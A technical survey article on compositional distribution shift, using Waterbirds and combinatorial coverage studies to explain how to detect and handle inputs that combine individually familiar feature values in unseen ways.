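# Detecting Unfamiliar Combinations of Familiar Features

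## What counts as an unfamiliar combination

In machine learning, an unfamiliar combination is a set of feature values that are each common in the training data but rarely or never occur together there. For example, a model may have learned from thousands of pictures of ducks and thousands of pictures of forests, but none of a duck in a forest. Such inputs cause trouble because a model can learn to depend on two features occurring together, and because a check that examines one feature at a time won't detect that the combination is unusual. Most research on the problem is part of the study of distribution shift, which covers differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

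The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a set of images that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the labels and backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", while the backgrounds show either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the test images, each type appears half the time on water and half on land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

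Waterbirds on land are rare in the original data. In one experiment in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) deleted the 56 training images that show this pairing and left the test set unchanged, so three of the four pairings of bird and background occur in training and the fourth appears only in testing. Of the 4,739 training images that remain, 1,057 show a waterbird and 3,498 show land. About 780 would show both if bird and background were unrelated, but none does.

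The marginal distribution of a feature gives how often each of its values occurs, ignoring all other features. In the reduced training set, 22% of images show a waterbird and 74% have a land background. The joint distribution gives how often each combination occurs. Here, 74% of images show landbirds on land, 22% show waterbirds on water, and 4% show landbirds on water. The support of a distribution is the set of values, or combinations of values, with non-zero probability. No image shows a waterbird on land, so that combination is outside the support of the joint distribution, even though "waterbird" and "land background" are each in the support of their marginal distributions.

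An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores an input and flags it as unlike the training data when the score passes a threshold. Two common metrics for these detectors are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly recognises 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class they call positive. If familiar inputs are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If OOD inputs are the positive class, it is the share of familiar inputs the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs.

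### The formal definition

Mahajan and colleagues call the change from their reduced training set to the full test set a compositional shift. They describe each input x by a list of attributes z = (z₁, …, zₘ), in this case bird type and background. Training data follow p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z), and test data follow q(x, z) = q(z) q(x | z). Let Z_train and Z_test be the sets of attribute combinations that occur in each, and let Z× be the set of all combinations one could assemble from single values that occur in training. The shift is compositional when

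- p(x | z) = q(x | z) for every z in Z×, and
- Z_test is not contained in Z_train but is contained in Z×.

The equality means the process producing inputs from attributes has not changed. Waterbirds on land look the same as before, and only their frequency differs. The equality has to hold for whole combinations because it fails for single attributes. The typical picture of a waterbird does change once half the waterbirds stand in forests. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same point from Yuval Atzmon and colleagues, who treat an image as the joint effect of an object and an attribute and so expect p(x | attribute, object) to stay stable while p(x | attribute) and p(x | object) vary. In practice the equality is a strong assumption. If the first photographs of waterbirds on land also come from a new camera, the shift is no longer purely compositional.

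Requiring Z_test to lie inside Z× rules out values that are themselves new. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) applies the word "compositional" only to problems that meet this requirement. If some component of the test data never occurred in training, one can still measure a model's performance, "but the problem is not compositional". Problems that meet the requirement can still be hard. In an experiment in the same paper, a model learned to draw images containing two small figures, or sprites, given the true description of each sprite. It fitted the training images almost perfectly but failed on a test set of all possible pairs, although it had trained on every individual sprite. Success on that test set would have been compositional generalization, the ability to respond correctly to unfamiliar combinations of known elements.

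Papers differ in what they call the problem and how strictly they define it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, call nearly the same thing "combination shift" and contrast it with "domain shift", where the test data come from a domain entirely missing from training. They doubt that it is reasonable to expect models to handle domain shift, asking whether a model can understand art after seeing only photographs. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, are stricter than Mahajan and colleagues, requiring that training and test data share no combinations. The full Waterbirds test set does not meet this standard because three of its four groups are familiar, though the waterbirds on land do on their own.

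Neighbouring kinds of shift differ in what was missing from training:

| Kind of shift | Waterbirds version | All single values in training? | All combinations in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | Waterbirds on land rise from 5% of waterbirds to half | Yes | Yes |
| Compositional shift | Waterbirds on land appear for the first time | Yes | No |
| New class or new value | Bats appear, or desert backgrounds | No | No |
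| Covariate shift | The mix of images changes; the labelling rule does not | Either | Either |

Covariate shift differs from the other entries in this table because its definition does not depend on which values or combinations were present before. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x).

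### Two features, with numbers

The smallest example has two features, A and B, that each take the value 0 or 1. In training, each is 1 half the time, and the two are always equal. In testing, each is still 1 half the time, but the two are independent.

| (A, B) | Training probability | Test probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 |

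Half of all test inputs are combinations that never occurred in training, but the separate histograms of A and B are unchanged. The mutual information between A and B does change. It measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the average of log₂ r, where the combination ratio r is the joint probability of two values divided by the product of their separate probabilities. In training, r = (1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2) = 2 for both combinations that occur, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In testing, r = (1/4)/(1/4) = 1 for every combination, so the mutual information is 0.

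The same ratio appears when one splits up the log-probability of an input. For any number of features,

log p(x) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(xᵢ) + log [ p(x) / Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ) ].

The sum on the left collects the marginal terms, one for each feature. It is low when the input contains a value that is rare on its own. The remaining term, the dependence term, is log r when there are two features. It is positive when the values occur together more often than they would if they were independent, zero when they occur together exactly that often, and strongly negative when each value is common but the pair is rare. Under the training distribution, the marginal terms for (1, 1) add up to −1 − 1 = −2 bits and the dependence term adds 1, giving −1, which is log₂ of the pair's probability, 1/2. For (0, 1), the marginal terms also add up to −2 bits, but the dependence term is minus infinity.

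An OOD detector that used only the marginal terms would therefore give all four combinations the same score. Its AUROC on this problem would be 0.5 (counting ties as half), however much training data it had. A detector with the right dependence term would have an AUROC of 1. Real detectors have to estimate that term from limited data, which is much harder than counting how often each single value occurs.

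For continuous features, *Deep into The Domain Shift* (2023) writes the joint density as the product of the marginal densities and a "copula" density, which captures all of the dependence between features and nothing about their marginals. It uses this factorization to measure differences in marginals and differences in dependence separately. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities over inputs drawn from one of them, splits in the same way. *Copula Variational Bayes inference via information geometry* (2018) writes it as the KL divergence between the copulas plus a KL divergence for each marginal, and notes that the total equals the mutual information when the marginals agree and the features are independent in one of the distributions. The same sum applies to the discrete A and B example, where the KL divergence from training to testing is 0 bits for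 each of the two marginals plus 1 bit for the dependence.

With more than two features, the average dependence term is called total correlation. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) checks numerically that total correlation can account for the whole divergence from an independent baseline, using a sampling scheme built so that every marginal matches. It also shows that total correlation breaks down further into a hierarchy. Checking features only in pairs can miss a dependence among three. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins, and a third feature C is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Then, for any two of the features, every pair of values occurs a quarter of the time, as it would if the features were independent, but half of the eight possible triples never occur.

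### The case for a separate kind

Many production systems compare each feature's current distribution with its distribution in training, one feature at a time, so they cannot detect a change that is only in how features combine. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol, describes such tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". More data does not help, because if each feature's own (marginal) distribution stays the same, the tests raise an alarm exactly as often as they would if nothing had changed. An adversary who controls one sensor in a network can exploit this by replaying the previous day's readings, which have the right marginal distribution but the wrong relation to the other sensors. Kulinski and colleagues simulate this attack by shuffling one column of the data, and detect it by testing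 whether each sensor's distribution given all the others has changed.

Tests that compare joint distributions can in principle detect unfamiliar combinations. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average features of two samples and, with a suitable kernel, responds to any difference between their joint distributions. Pullu and colleagues tried a fast version on a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows. They report that it caught 80.4% of strong artificial drifts at a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but became unreliable when the drift altered about half a percent of rows or fewer. These figures are only loosely relevant here, because the tests ran on features and a synthetic target together, and the drift could also change the target's marginal distribution. They do suggest that a few unfamiliar combinations in a large batch will be hard to find by comparing batches.

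The pure case may arise less often than it seems. Waterbirds is not an example, because water backgrounds make up about 26% of the training images and half of the test images. A test on the background alone would detect a shift because water had become more common, but it would reveal nothing about waterbirds on land.

The density also splits into marginal terms, one for each feature, and a separate term for their combination, which can vary without limit while the marginal terms stay the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) makes a related division between shifts that change how often an attribute takes each value and shifts that change how the label depends on the attribute. The first kind includes under-represented and unseen values. The second includes spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that need not hold elsewhere. In the most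 extreme spurious correlations, a pairing of label and attribute is absent altogether. The taxonomy doesn't give this case a separate name, which is some evidence that it doesn't need one.

The argument with the most experimental support concerns remedies. The table gives worst-group accuracy (accuracy on whichever of the four Waterbirds groups the model does worst on) before and after removing mismatched groups from training.

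| Method | Groups removed | All groups present | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mahajan and colleagues* | | | |
| Ordinary training | Waterbirds on land | 62.3% | 38.3% |
| GroupDRO | Waterbirds on land | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Compositional risk minimization | Waterbirds on land | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| *Roder and Schweighofer* | | | |
| Ordinary training | Both mismatched groups | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | Both mismatched groups | 82.2% | 27.6% |
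| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Both mismatched groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |

GroupDRO trains a model to do as well as possible on its worst group, and DFR retrains the last layer of a network on data with equal numbers from each group. Both are good remedies for rarity. Neither has anything to work with when a group is empty, because a group with no examples contributes no loss and no amount of reweighting turns zero images into some. Deleting 56 images, about 1% of the training set, cost GroupDRO 20 points. (The two studies trained their models differently, so their rows are comparable only within each study.)

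Methods that succeed rely on an assumption about how features combine. Compositional risk minimization assumes that each attribute contributes its own additive term to the log-density of the image, which lets it infer a missing group from certain patterns of groups that are present. Roder and Schweighofer instead create the missing images. They train a small network on 287 hand-labelled pictures to separate bird from background, then paste birds onto other birds' backgrounds. When both mismatched groups were missing, their worst-group accuracy was 13 points above the best alternative. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) takes a similar approach to face photographs that lack, for example, blond women. It trains an image generator to treat the attributes as separable. It also points out that collecting real images of the missing combinations is seldom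 feasible, because 40 yes-or-no attributes allow over a trillion combinations.

The remedies do not divide cleanly. Background swapping also gave the best worst-group accuracy when the rare groups were present, by about two points. Compositional risk minimization, however, was slightly behind GroupDRO on the full data and well ahead once a group was missing. Removing both mismatched groups creates a harder problem than removing one, because bird and background then coincide perfectly, like A and B, and the training labels don't show whether they refer to the bird or the background.

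### Objections

A statistician could classify unfamiliar combinations as covariate shift, provided the distribution of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, classifies the test set of COGS, a benchmark of compositional generalization, as covariate shift. Its taxonomy lists "compositional" as a type of generalisation, on a separate axis from the type of shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also gives as an example of covariate shift a case where the dependence between features changes but each feature's own distribution does not, and it shows that single-feature tests miss this change. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports this classification with a theorem that the total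 shift in inputs and labels is the sum of only two parts, covariate shift and concept shift (a change in labels given inputs).

The objection is a good reason not to add a row to that particular list, but it is weaker as advice. "Covariate shift" covers everything from a brighter lens to a missing pairing, and the usual correction, weighting each training input by q(x)/p(x), requires dividing by zero where p(x) = 0. The classification also doesn't always hold. Mahajan and colleagues point out that q(z | x) differs from p(z | x) in their setting. For example, a blurred picture might clearly show a forest but leave the type of bird unclear. In the reduced training set, every bird in a forest is a landbird, so the label "landbird" is certain. In the test set, half the waterbirds are also in forests, so the label is uncertain. The correct probability of the label has changed for the same input,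 which covariate shift doesn't allow. The compositional case reduces to covariate shift only where the input fully determines the label. According to *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), even the original Waterbirds data likely show both covariate shift and label shift, which is a change in how common each class is.

Another complaint is that the line between "absent" and "rare" is blurry. The formal definition depends on whether a combination's probability is zero, which no finite dataset can establish. A pairing that occurs once in 5,000 images has a 38% chance of being missing from a training set the size of Waterbirds. Camposampiero and colleagues used a graded scale in their evaluation. They counted how many attributes a test input shared with its nearest training example, from none (a test of unseen values) to all (an ordinary test), and trained over 5,000 models along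 that scale. No model generalised properly when no attributes were shared, almost all were perfect when every attribute was shared, and in between accuracy mostly rose with the number shared.

This does show that a practical check needs a threshold, which is why "unfamiliar" here includes very rare combinations. It is less clear whether anything special happens when a combination is entirely absent. In the A and B example, if the mismatched pairs made up 1% of training instead of none, the KL divergence from testing to training would be 2.3 bits. At 0.01% it would be 5.6 bits. By that measure, the difference grows gradually as the pairs get rarer, then jumps to infinity when there are none. The accuracy figures for Waterbirds compare 56 images with none, with nothing in between, so they cannot establish whether accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly at zero.

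The most serious objection is that the label depends on which features are listed. Suppose the list also includes a feature D, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 otherwise. D is always 0 in training but is 1 half the time in testing. The unfamiliar combination of old values is now a new value of a single feature, which even the most basic monitor would catch. Describing the data by A and D alone loses no information and keeps the 1 bit of divergence, but moves all of it from the dependence term to the marginal term for D. Density has a similar weakness. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that re-expressing the same continuous data in other coordinates can change which inputs have low density, even when the density model is perfect, and concludes that detection needs prior knowledge about what matters.

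An input is therefore an unfamiliar combination only relative to a list of features, and a claim to have found one means little without that list. This is a real drawback for images and text, where a model receives pixels or characters and someone has to choose the features. But once the list is fixed, whether the pair (0, 1) occurred in training is a fact about the data. The feature D is also easy to propose only after one knows that A and B might differ. With 40 binary attributes, there are 780 such "differs from" features for pairs alone, and monitoring all of them amounts to checking pairs of attributes for unfamiliar combinations.

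## Choosing the features and counting the combinations covered

A check for unfamiliar combinations requires two decisions: which features describe an input, and how many of them to consider together. This number is called the interaction order (two for pairs, three for triples). Each decision leaves some unfamiliar combinations that the check cannot detect, whatever scoring method it uses.

### Which features to use

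The easiest features to use are attributes that someone has already recorded, such as bird type and background in Waterbirds. Their meaning is clear, so when a pair is missing, whoever collects the data knows what to photograph next. But counting combinations can't reveal gaps in attributes nobody recorded. Waterbirds doesn't record whether a bird is flying, so its attributes can't show whether the training images include ducks flying over trees. Recorded values can also be too coarse. "Land" covers two kinds of forest, and if landbirds had appeared in front of only one of them, "landbird, land" would still count as a familiar pair.

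Bird type is also the label the model has to predict. A count that includes the label is useful for auditing a labelled dataset, but not for screening a new photograph, because nobody knows the photograph's label yet.

Exact readings of measurements such as temperature or brightness rarely recur, so researchers usually sort them into bins. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide each continuous feature into five groups. Differences within a bin are then lost. Suppose height and weight each have a "medium" bin, and taller people in the training data are always heavier. The pair "medium, medium" counts as covered, even for someone at the short end of medium height and the heavy end of medium weight. Narrower bins would separate that person from the rest, but they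 also create more pairs. Two features with five bins each have 25 pairs, and with twenty bins each they have 400, many of which a modest dataset will never fill.

Images and text rarely come with a useful list of attributes, so researchers often learn features from the data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues describe handwritten digits from MNIST by four features: the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness (in four bins) and a learned "region". To get the region, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They reduced those numbers to two dimensions and divided the resulting square into 25 cells. The cells have no names, so someone who learns that no training image of a 4 falls in a certain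 cell still doesn't know what kind of 4 to collect.

Learned features can also mix attributes a person would keep separate. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) edit images with StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal controls should each alter one visible attribute. They cite a disentanglement score of 0.75 for these controls, the best available for their purpose, and accept that adding glasses to a face may also slightly change the eyebrows. A count of glasses-and-eyebrows combinations based on such controls would be unreliable.

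If two features A and B are always equal in training, a network can reconstruct both from a single number, and training does not push it to represent them separately. An input in which A and B differ may then get the same code as a familiar one. A detector for a named concept, such as forest, can fail in the same way. It may respond partly to landbirds if every forest in its training data contained one. If there is another, broader dataset in which the features vary separately, it is safer to learn them from that.

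### How many features to consider together

Fifty binary features form 1,225 pairs with four possible values each, or 4,900 pair values. The same count for triples is 156,800. All 50 features together have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so a million training examples would cover at most about one in a billion of them. If a detector checks all 50 features together, nearly every input is new, so a novelty flag carries almost no information.

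Novelty at full order, meaning a new combination of all the features, can matter very little. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mushroom dataset with 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, but only 8,124 records. No two records are the same, so every mushroom would count as unfamiliar relative to the others. Yet a sum of separate effects, one per feature, reproduces a classifier's predictions on these records almost perfectly.

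Even at moderate orders, many combinations can be missing from the training data when values are rare. Suppose several independent features each take some value in 5% of inputs. Among 10,000 training examples, we would expect 25 with a given pair of those values, 1.25 with a given triple and 0.06 with a given set of four. The absence of the set of four is therefore normal and doesn't suggest that the features are related. The smallest dataset in Cody and Freeman's study has 178 wines and 13 measurements. Five bins per measurement give 446,875 possible four-way combinations, and the 142 wines in a training split can't cover more than 23% of them.

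Stopping at pairs has the opposite risk, as in the earlier example where C is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Every training example then has an even number of ones:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If one of the four missing triples (001, 010, 100 and 111) appears during use, a pairwise check will pass it as familiar, no matter how many training examples there are.

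People often borrow a limit on the number of features per combination from software testing, where studies attribute most faults to interactions among two, three or four components. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) consider combinations of up to six features for this reason in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*. But the software studies concern software in general, and they're a poor guide to models that learn from data, which can pick up an interaction among any number of features if it helps them fit the data.

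### Which interactions matter

Counting every triple is wasteful if few triples affect the outcome. One can instead count pairs everywhere and go higher only for groups of features that act jointly on the label or on the model's output. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the usual definition. A function f has an interaction among a set of features I if no sum of functions that each ignore one of those features can equal it:

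f(x) ≠ Σ_{i∈I} fᵢ(x without xᵢ).

In a film review, "not" and "good" interact, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests one candidate group of features at a time for an interaction, so the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features in the group, and some will come out positive by chance. Another method checks whether the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ differs from zero, but this fails for networks made of piecewise-linear units, which are very common. The lasso, a form of regression that shrinks unimportant coefficients to zero, is faster, but the user has to list the candidate terms beforehand. Neural interaction detection avoids such a list by looking for features with strong weights into the same hidden unit of a trained network. Under Tsang and colleagues' definition, whenever three features interact,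 so does every pair among them. This shortens the search, because a pair that doesn't interact rules out every larger group that contains it.

Functional ANOVA also measures how much each group contributes. It writes the function as

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x),

with a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair and so on up to all d features. When the features are independent, the pair term is

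fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f].

For example, let f be the AND function of two fair coins, which is 1 when both show 1 and 0 otherwise. Then E[f] is 1/4 and E[f | x₁ = 1] is 1/2, so the pair term at (1, 1) is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4. It is also 1/4 at (0, 0) and −1/4 at the two mismatched points, which is the "exclusive or" pattern. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that the OR function contains the same pattern with the signs reversed, although AND and OR look like different interactions. A function that depends only on whether three fair coins show an even number of ones has a triple term but no pair terms. So testing pairs can rule out triples under Tsang and colleagues' definition, but not for the ANOVA terms.

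In real data the features are usually correlated, and the formula for the pair term breaks down because E[f | x₁] also picks up the effects of whatever tends to accompany x₁. The generalized version replaces it with a condition. For every group S and every smaller group T inside it,

E[f_S(x_S) g(x_T)] = 0 for every function g,

so that each term contains only what no smaller group of its features can explain. Until recently, finding these terms meant solving an optimisation problem or restricting the model, for instance to decision trees. In 2026 Ferrere and colleagues gave an explicit formula for categorical features, and then one for continuous features in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026). Both build the terms from simple functions divided by the probability, or density, of the values concerned, so one only has to estimate coefficients.

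The terms are unique, however, only if every combination has a non-zero probability, so they aren't unique when a combination is missing. Suppose the training data contain (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) but never (1, 1). A model with a constant and two main effects can fit any three values perfectly, and it predicts f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) for (1, 1). A model with an interaction can fit the data just as well and predict any other value for (1, 1). The same problem arises in the Waterbirds dataset when it has no images of waterbirds on land. The data can't show whether the missing combination affects the label, so deciding that requires knowledge of the subject.

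If one can make an input containing the missing pair, one can still test what the trained model does with it. Lengerich and colleagues stress that interaction terms depend on the data distribution one assumes. Weighting combinations by their training frequency gives the missing pair no weight, whereas weighting them all equally includes it. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) applies a simple version of this idea to models that predict the effect of altering two genes at once. It subtracts the two single-gene effects from the model's prediction for an unseen pair and treats a large remainder as a warning, because the model has predicted a strong interaction without training data on that pair. A small remainder doesn't prove the prediction is safe, since the real genes may interact strongly. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) proves that data with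 only one active factor at a time can determine the response to combinations, but only within a restricted class of models. The result depends on an assumption about how features combine, as did the remedies that succeeded on Waterbirds.

How many features to consider in combination depends on the task. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, main effects and pairs together reproduced more than 80% of the variance in model predictions on all six real datasets, which ranged from bicycle rentals to superconductors. But when Ferrere and colleagues applied their categorical method to a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explained 0.3% of the variance. This makes sense because a card's rank means little without the other cards. All these percentages were calculated on the available data, so a high one doesn't rule out a strong interaction in a combination missing from that data.

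### Measuring coverage

Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing, where engineers look for a small set of tests that exercises every pair or triple of settings. For a dataset D, let Dₜ be the set of t-way combinations that appear in at least one example, and let Uₜ be the set of all valid ones. The t-way combinatorial coverage is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|.

The word "valid" matters. A handwritten 0 always has a closed loop, so "0, no loop" shouldn't count as a gap.

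Listing everything valid is often hard, and much of it may never occur in practice. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets with each other. Their set-difference combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations in a new dataset N that are absent from the training set T:

SDCCₜ(N, T) = |Nₜ ∖ Tₜ| / |Nₜ|.

It is 0 when the training data contains every combination in the new data and 1 when the training data contains none of them. Here is a small example with three features.

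| Image | Bird | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | waterbird | water | day |
| Training 2 | waterbird | water | dusk |
| Training 3 | landbird | land | day |
| Training 4 | landbird | land | dusk |
| Training 5 | landbird | water | day |
| New 1 | waterbird | land | day |
| New 2 | landbird | land | day |
| New 3 | waterbird | water | dusk |

There are 12 possible pair values (three pairs of features with four values each) and eight possible triples. Training contains every pair value except "waterbird, land".

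| Measure | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the training set, CC(T) | 11/12 = 0.92 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| New combinations absent from training, SDCC(N, T) | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Training combinations absent from new data, SDCC(T, N) | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

SDCC(N, T) measures unfamiliar combinations. The reverse set difference, SDCC(T, N), measures the share of the training data's combinations that are missing from the new data. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* also defines a stricter "simple" coverage, the share of feature groups for which every combination of values appears. In the example it is 2/3 for pairs, because only the pair of bird and background is missing a combination. For the even-parity data, ordinary coverage is 1 for pairs and 1/2 for triples.

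None of these measures accounts for frequency. If the new data contained a thousand copies of the waterbird on land, SDCC(N, T) for pairs would still be 0.13. A combination that occurs once in training also counts as fully covered, even though a model may learn nothing from a single example.

### Do uncovered combinations predict errors?

The most detailed test is Cody and colleagues' MNIST study. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. The network reached 99% accuracy on held-out upright images. They counted an image as uncovered if any of its six pairs of feature values was absent from the upright digits.

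| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

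At every angle the network did much worse on uncovered images. The effect seems to come from combinations and not just from odd regions of the learned space. When Cody and colleagues relaxed the rule and marked every image in an affected region as uncovered, most of the difference disappeared, and at 75° and 90° the network did slightly better on the "uncovered" images.

Across a whole dataset, though, the share of unfamiliar pairs did not track accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose as accuracy fell. Most errors occurred on covered images. At 45°, uncovered images made up 17% of the total and about a quarter of the errors. Rotation wasn't on the list of features, and the check detected it only indirectly, through the learned region. Without that region, Cody and colleagues found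 no correlation between coverage and error.

Including the digit itself as a feature further complicates the result. A rotated 4 may count as uncovered because it lands in a region where upright 7s appeared but upright 4s never did. In that case, the check has detected a 4 that looks like a 7, which was possible only because the correct label was included in its input.

Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. Li and colleagues objected that most of the combinations in such a space are adversarial inputs, which never arise naturally, and that coverage didn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. The set difference answers the first objection, since it counts only combinations that occur in real data. But the second objection was about coverage of a network's internal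 neurons, so a correlation for features of the data doesn't refute it.

The same study gives some support for collecting more varied training data. One network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15°, and another on 12,000 digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On test images at 30°, 45° and 60°, the second network had 232 uncovered images and 85% accuracy on covered ones, compared with 1,337 and 75% for the first. But the second network had more training data and had already seen one of the three test angles. There were only 10,000 images per angle, so the test at 30° appears to include images it trained on. Cody and colleagues also fine-tuned the upright-digit network on uncovered images alone, but its accuracy on rotated digits didn't improve.

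Cody and Freeman looked for a more general pattern in six public datasets: wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset and grouped the test examples by whether they were classified correctly. For combinations of two to four features, they computed the share of training combinations absent from each group. The difference between the two groups was close to zero in only one of the 18 pairings of dataset and classifier. They repeated the analysis after metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples from different classes lie further apart. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in 10 pairings, did not change it significantly in five, and reduced it in three, all on the rice data.

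This evidence is weaker than it appears, partly because the two groups differ in size. If a classifier gets 92% right, as one did on the rice data, the correct group is more than eleven times as large as the incorrect one, so it will contain more of the training combinations even if errors fall at random. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause. The metric-learning methods also used all the data, including the test labels. A fairer test would compare groups of equal size, or compare error rates on covered and uncovered inputs, as the MNIST study did.

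The pilot study *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that uneven frequencies of combinations could raise or lower performance, that standard measures of feature importance didn't predict which, and that adding data didn't always help. Katragadda and colleagues used missing combinations to choose which examples to label, giving a missing combination of t features a weight of 1/t. Multiplying this weight by the model's uncertainty gave the best result in six of their comparisons, while an older method that ignores coverage gave the best result in seven. On this evidence, missing combinations are worth testing, but their absence from the data is a poor basis for predicting the model's error rate on them.

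### Testing combinations directly

If someone can produce the missing combinations, they can test the model on them. Chen and colleagues do this with generated images, changing one StyleGAN control at a time and leaving the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. Changing the eyebrows, expression or sunlight made a glasses detector less confident and sometimes reversed its prediction. Their method finds combinations one change away from an ordinary image, so it would miss a failure that occurs only with two changes at once.

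The number of tests grows quickly when changes are combined. With three kinds of image distortion at five strengths each, there are 15 single tests, 75 double tests and 125 triple tests. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) run only the single and double tests, then train a random forest on the results to predict accuracy on the triple tests. Across four vision tasks and one language task, the error in predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of tests, was mostly below 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the model. The error reached 11 points where all three distortions were strong, which is probably where a user would most want an accurate prediction. Arif and colleagues also suggest that if every pair of distortions acts independently, all three together probably will. The even-parity data are a counterexample, although the inference may be reasonable for distortions that degrade an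 image gradually.

Average accuracy can also hide failures on particular inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) applied 20 versions of image damage (such as blur) and 20 versions of text damage (such as typing errors) to 1,500 questions about images, first separately and then in all 400 combinations. Two Qwen models each failed at least one combined test on 26–29% of the questions for which they had passed all 40 separate tests. They failed fewer than 0.6% of all combined tests on these questions, so average accuracy would have shown almost nothing wrong. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so most were not random errors. Passing tests on each change separately is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the changes together, though these experiments don't establish which combinations were missing from the models' training data.

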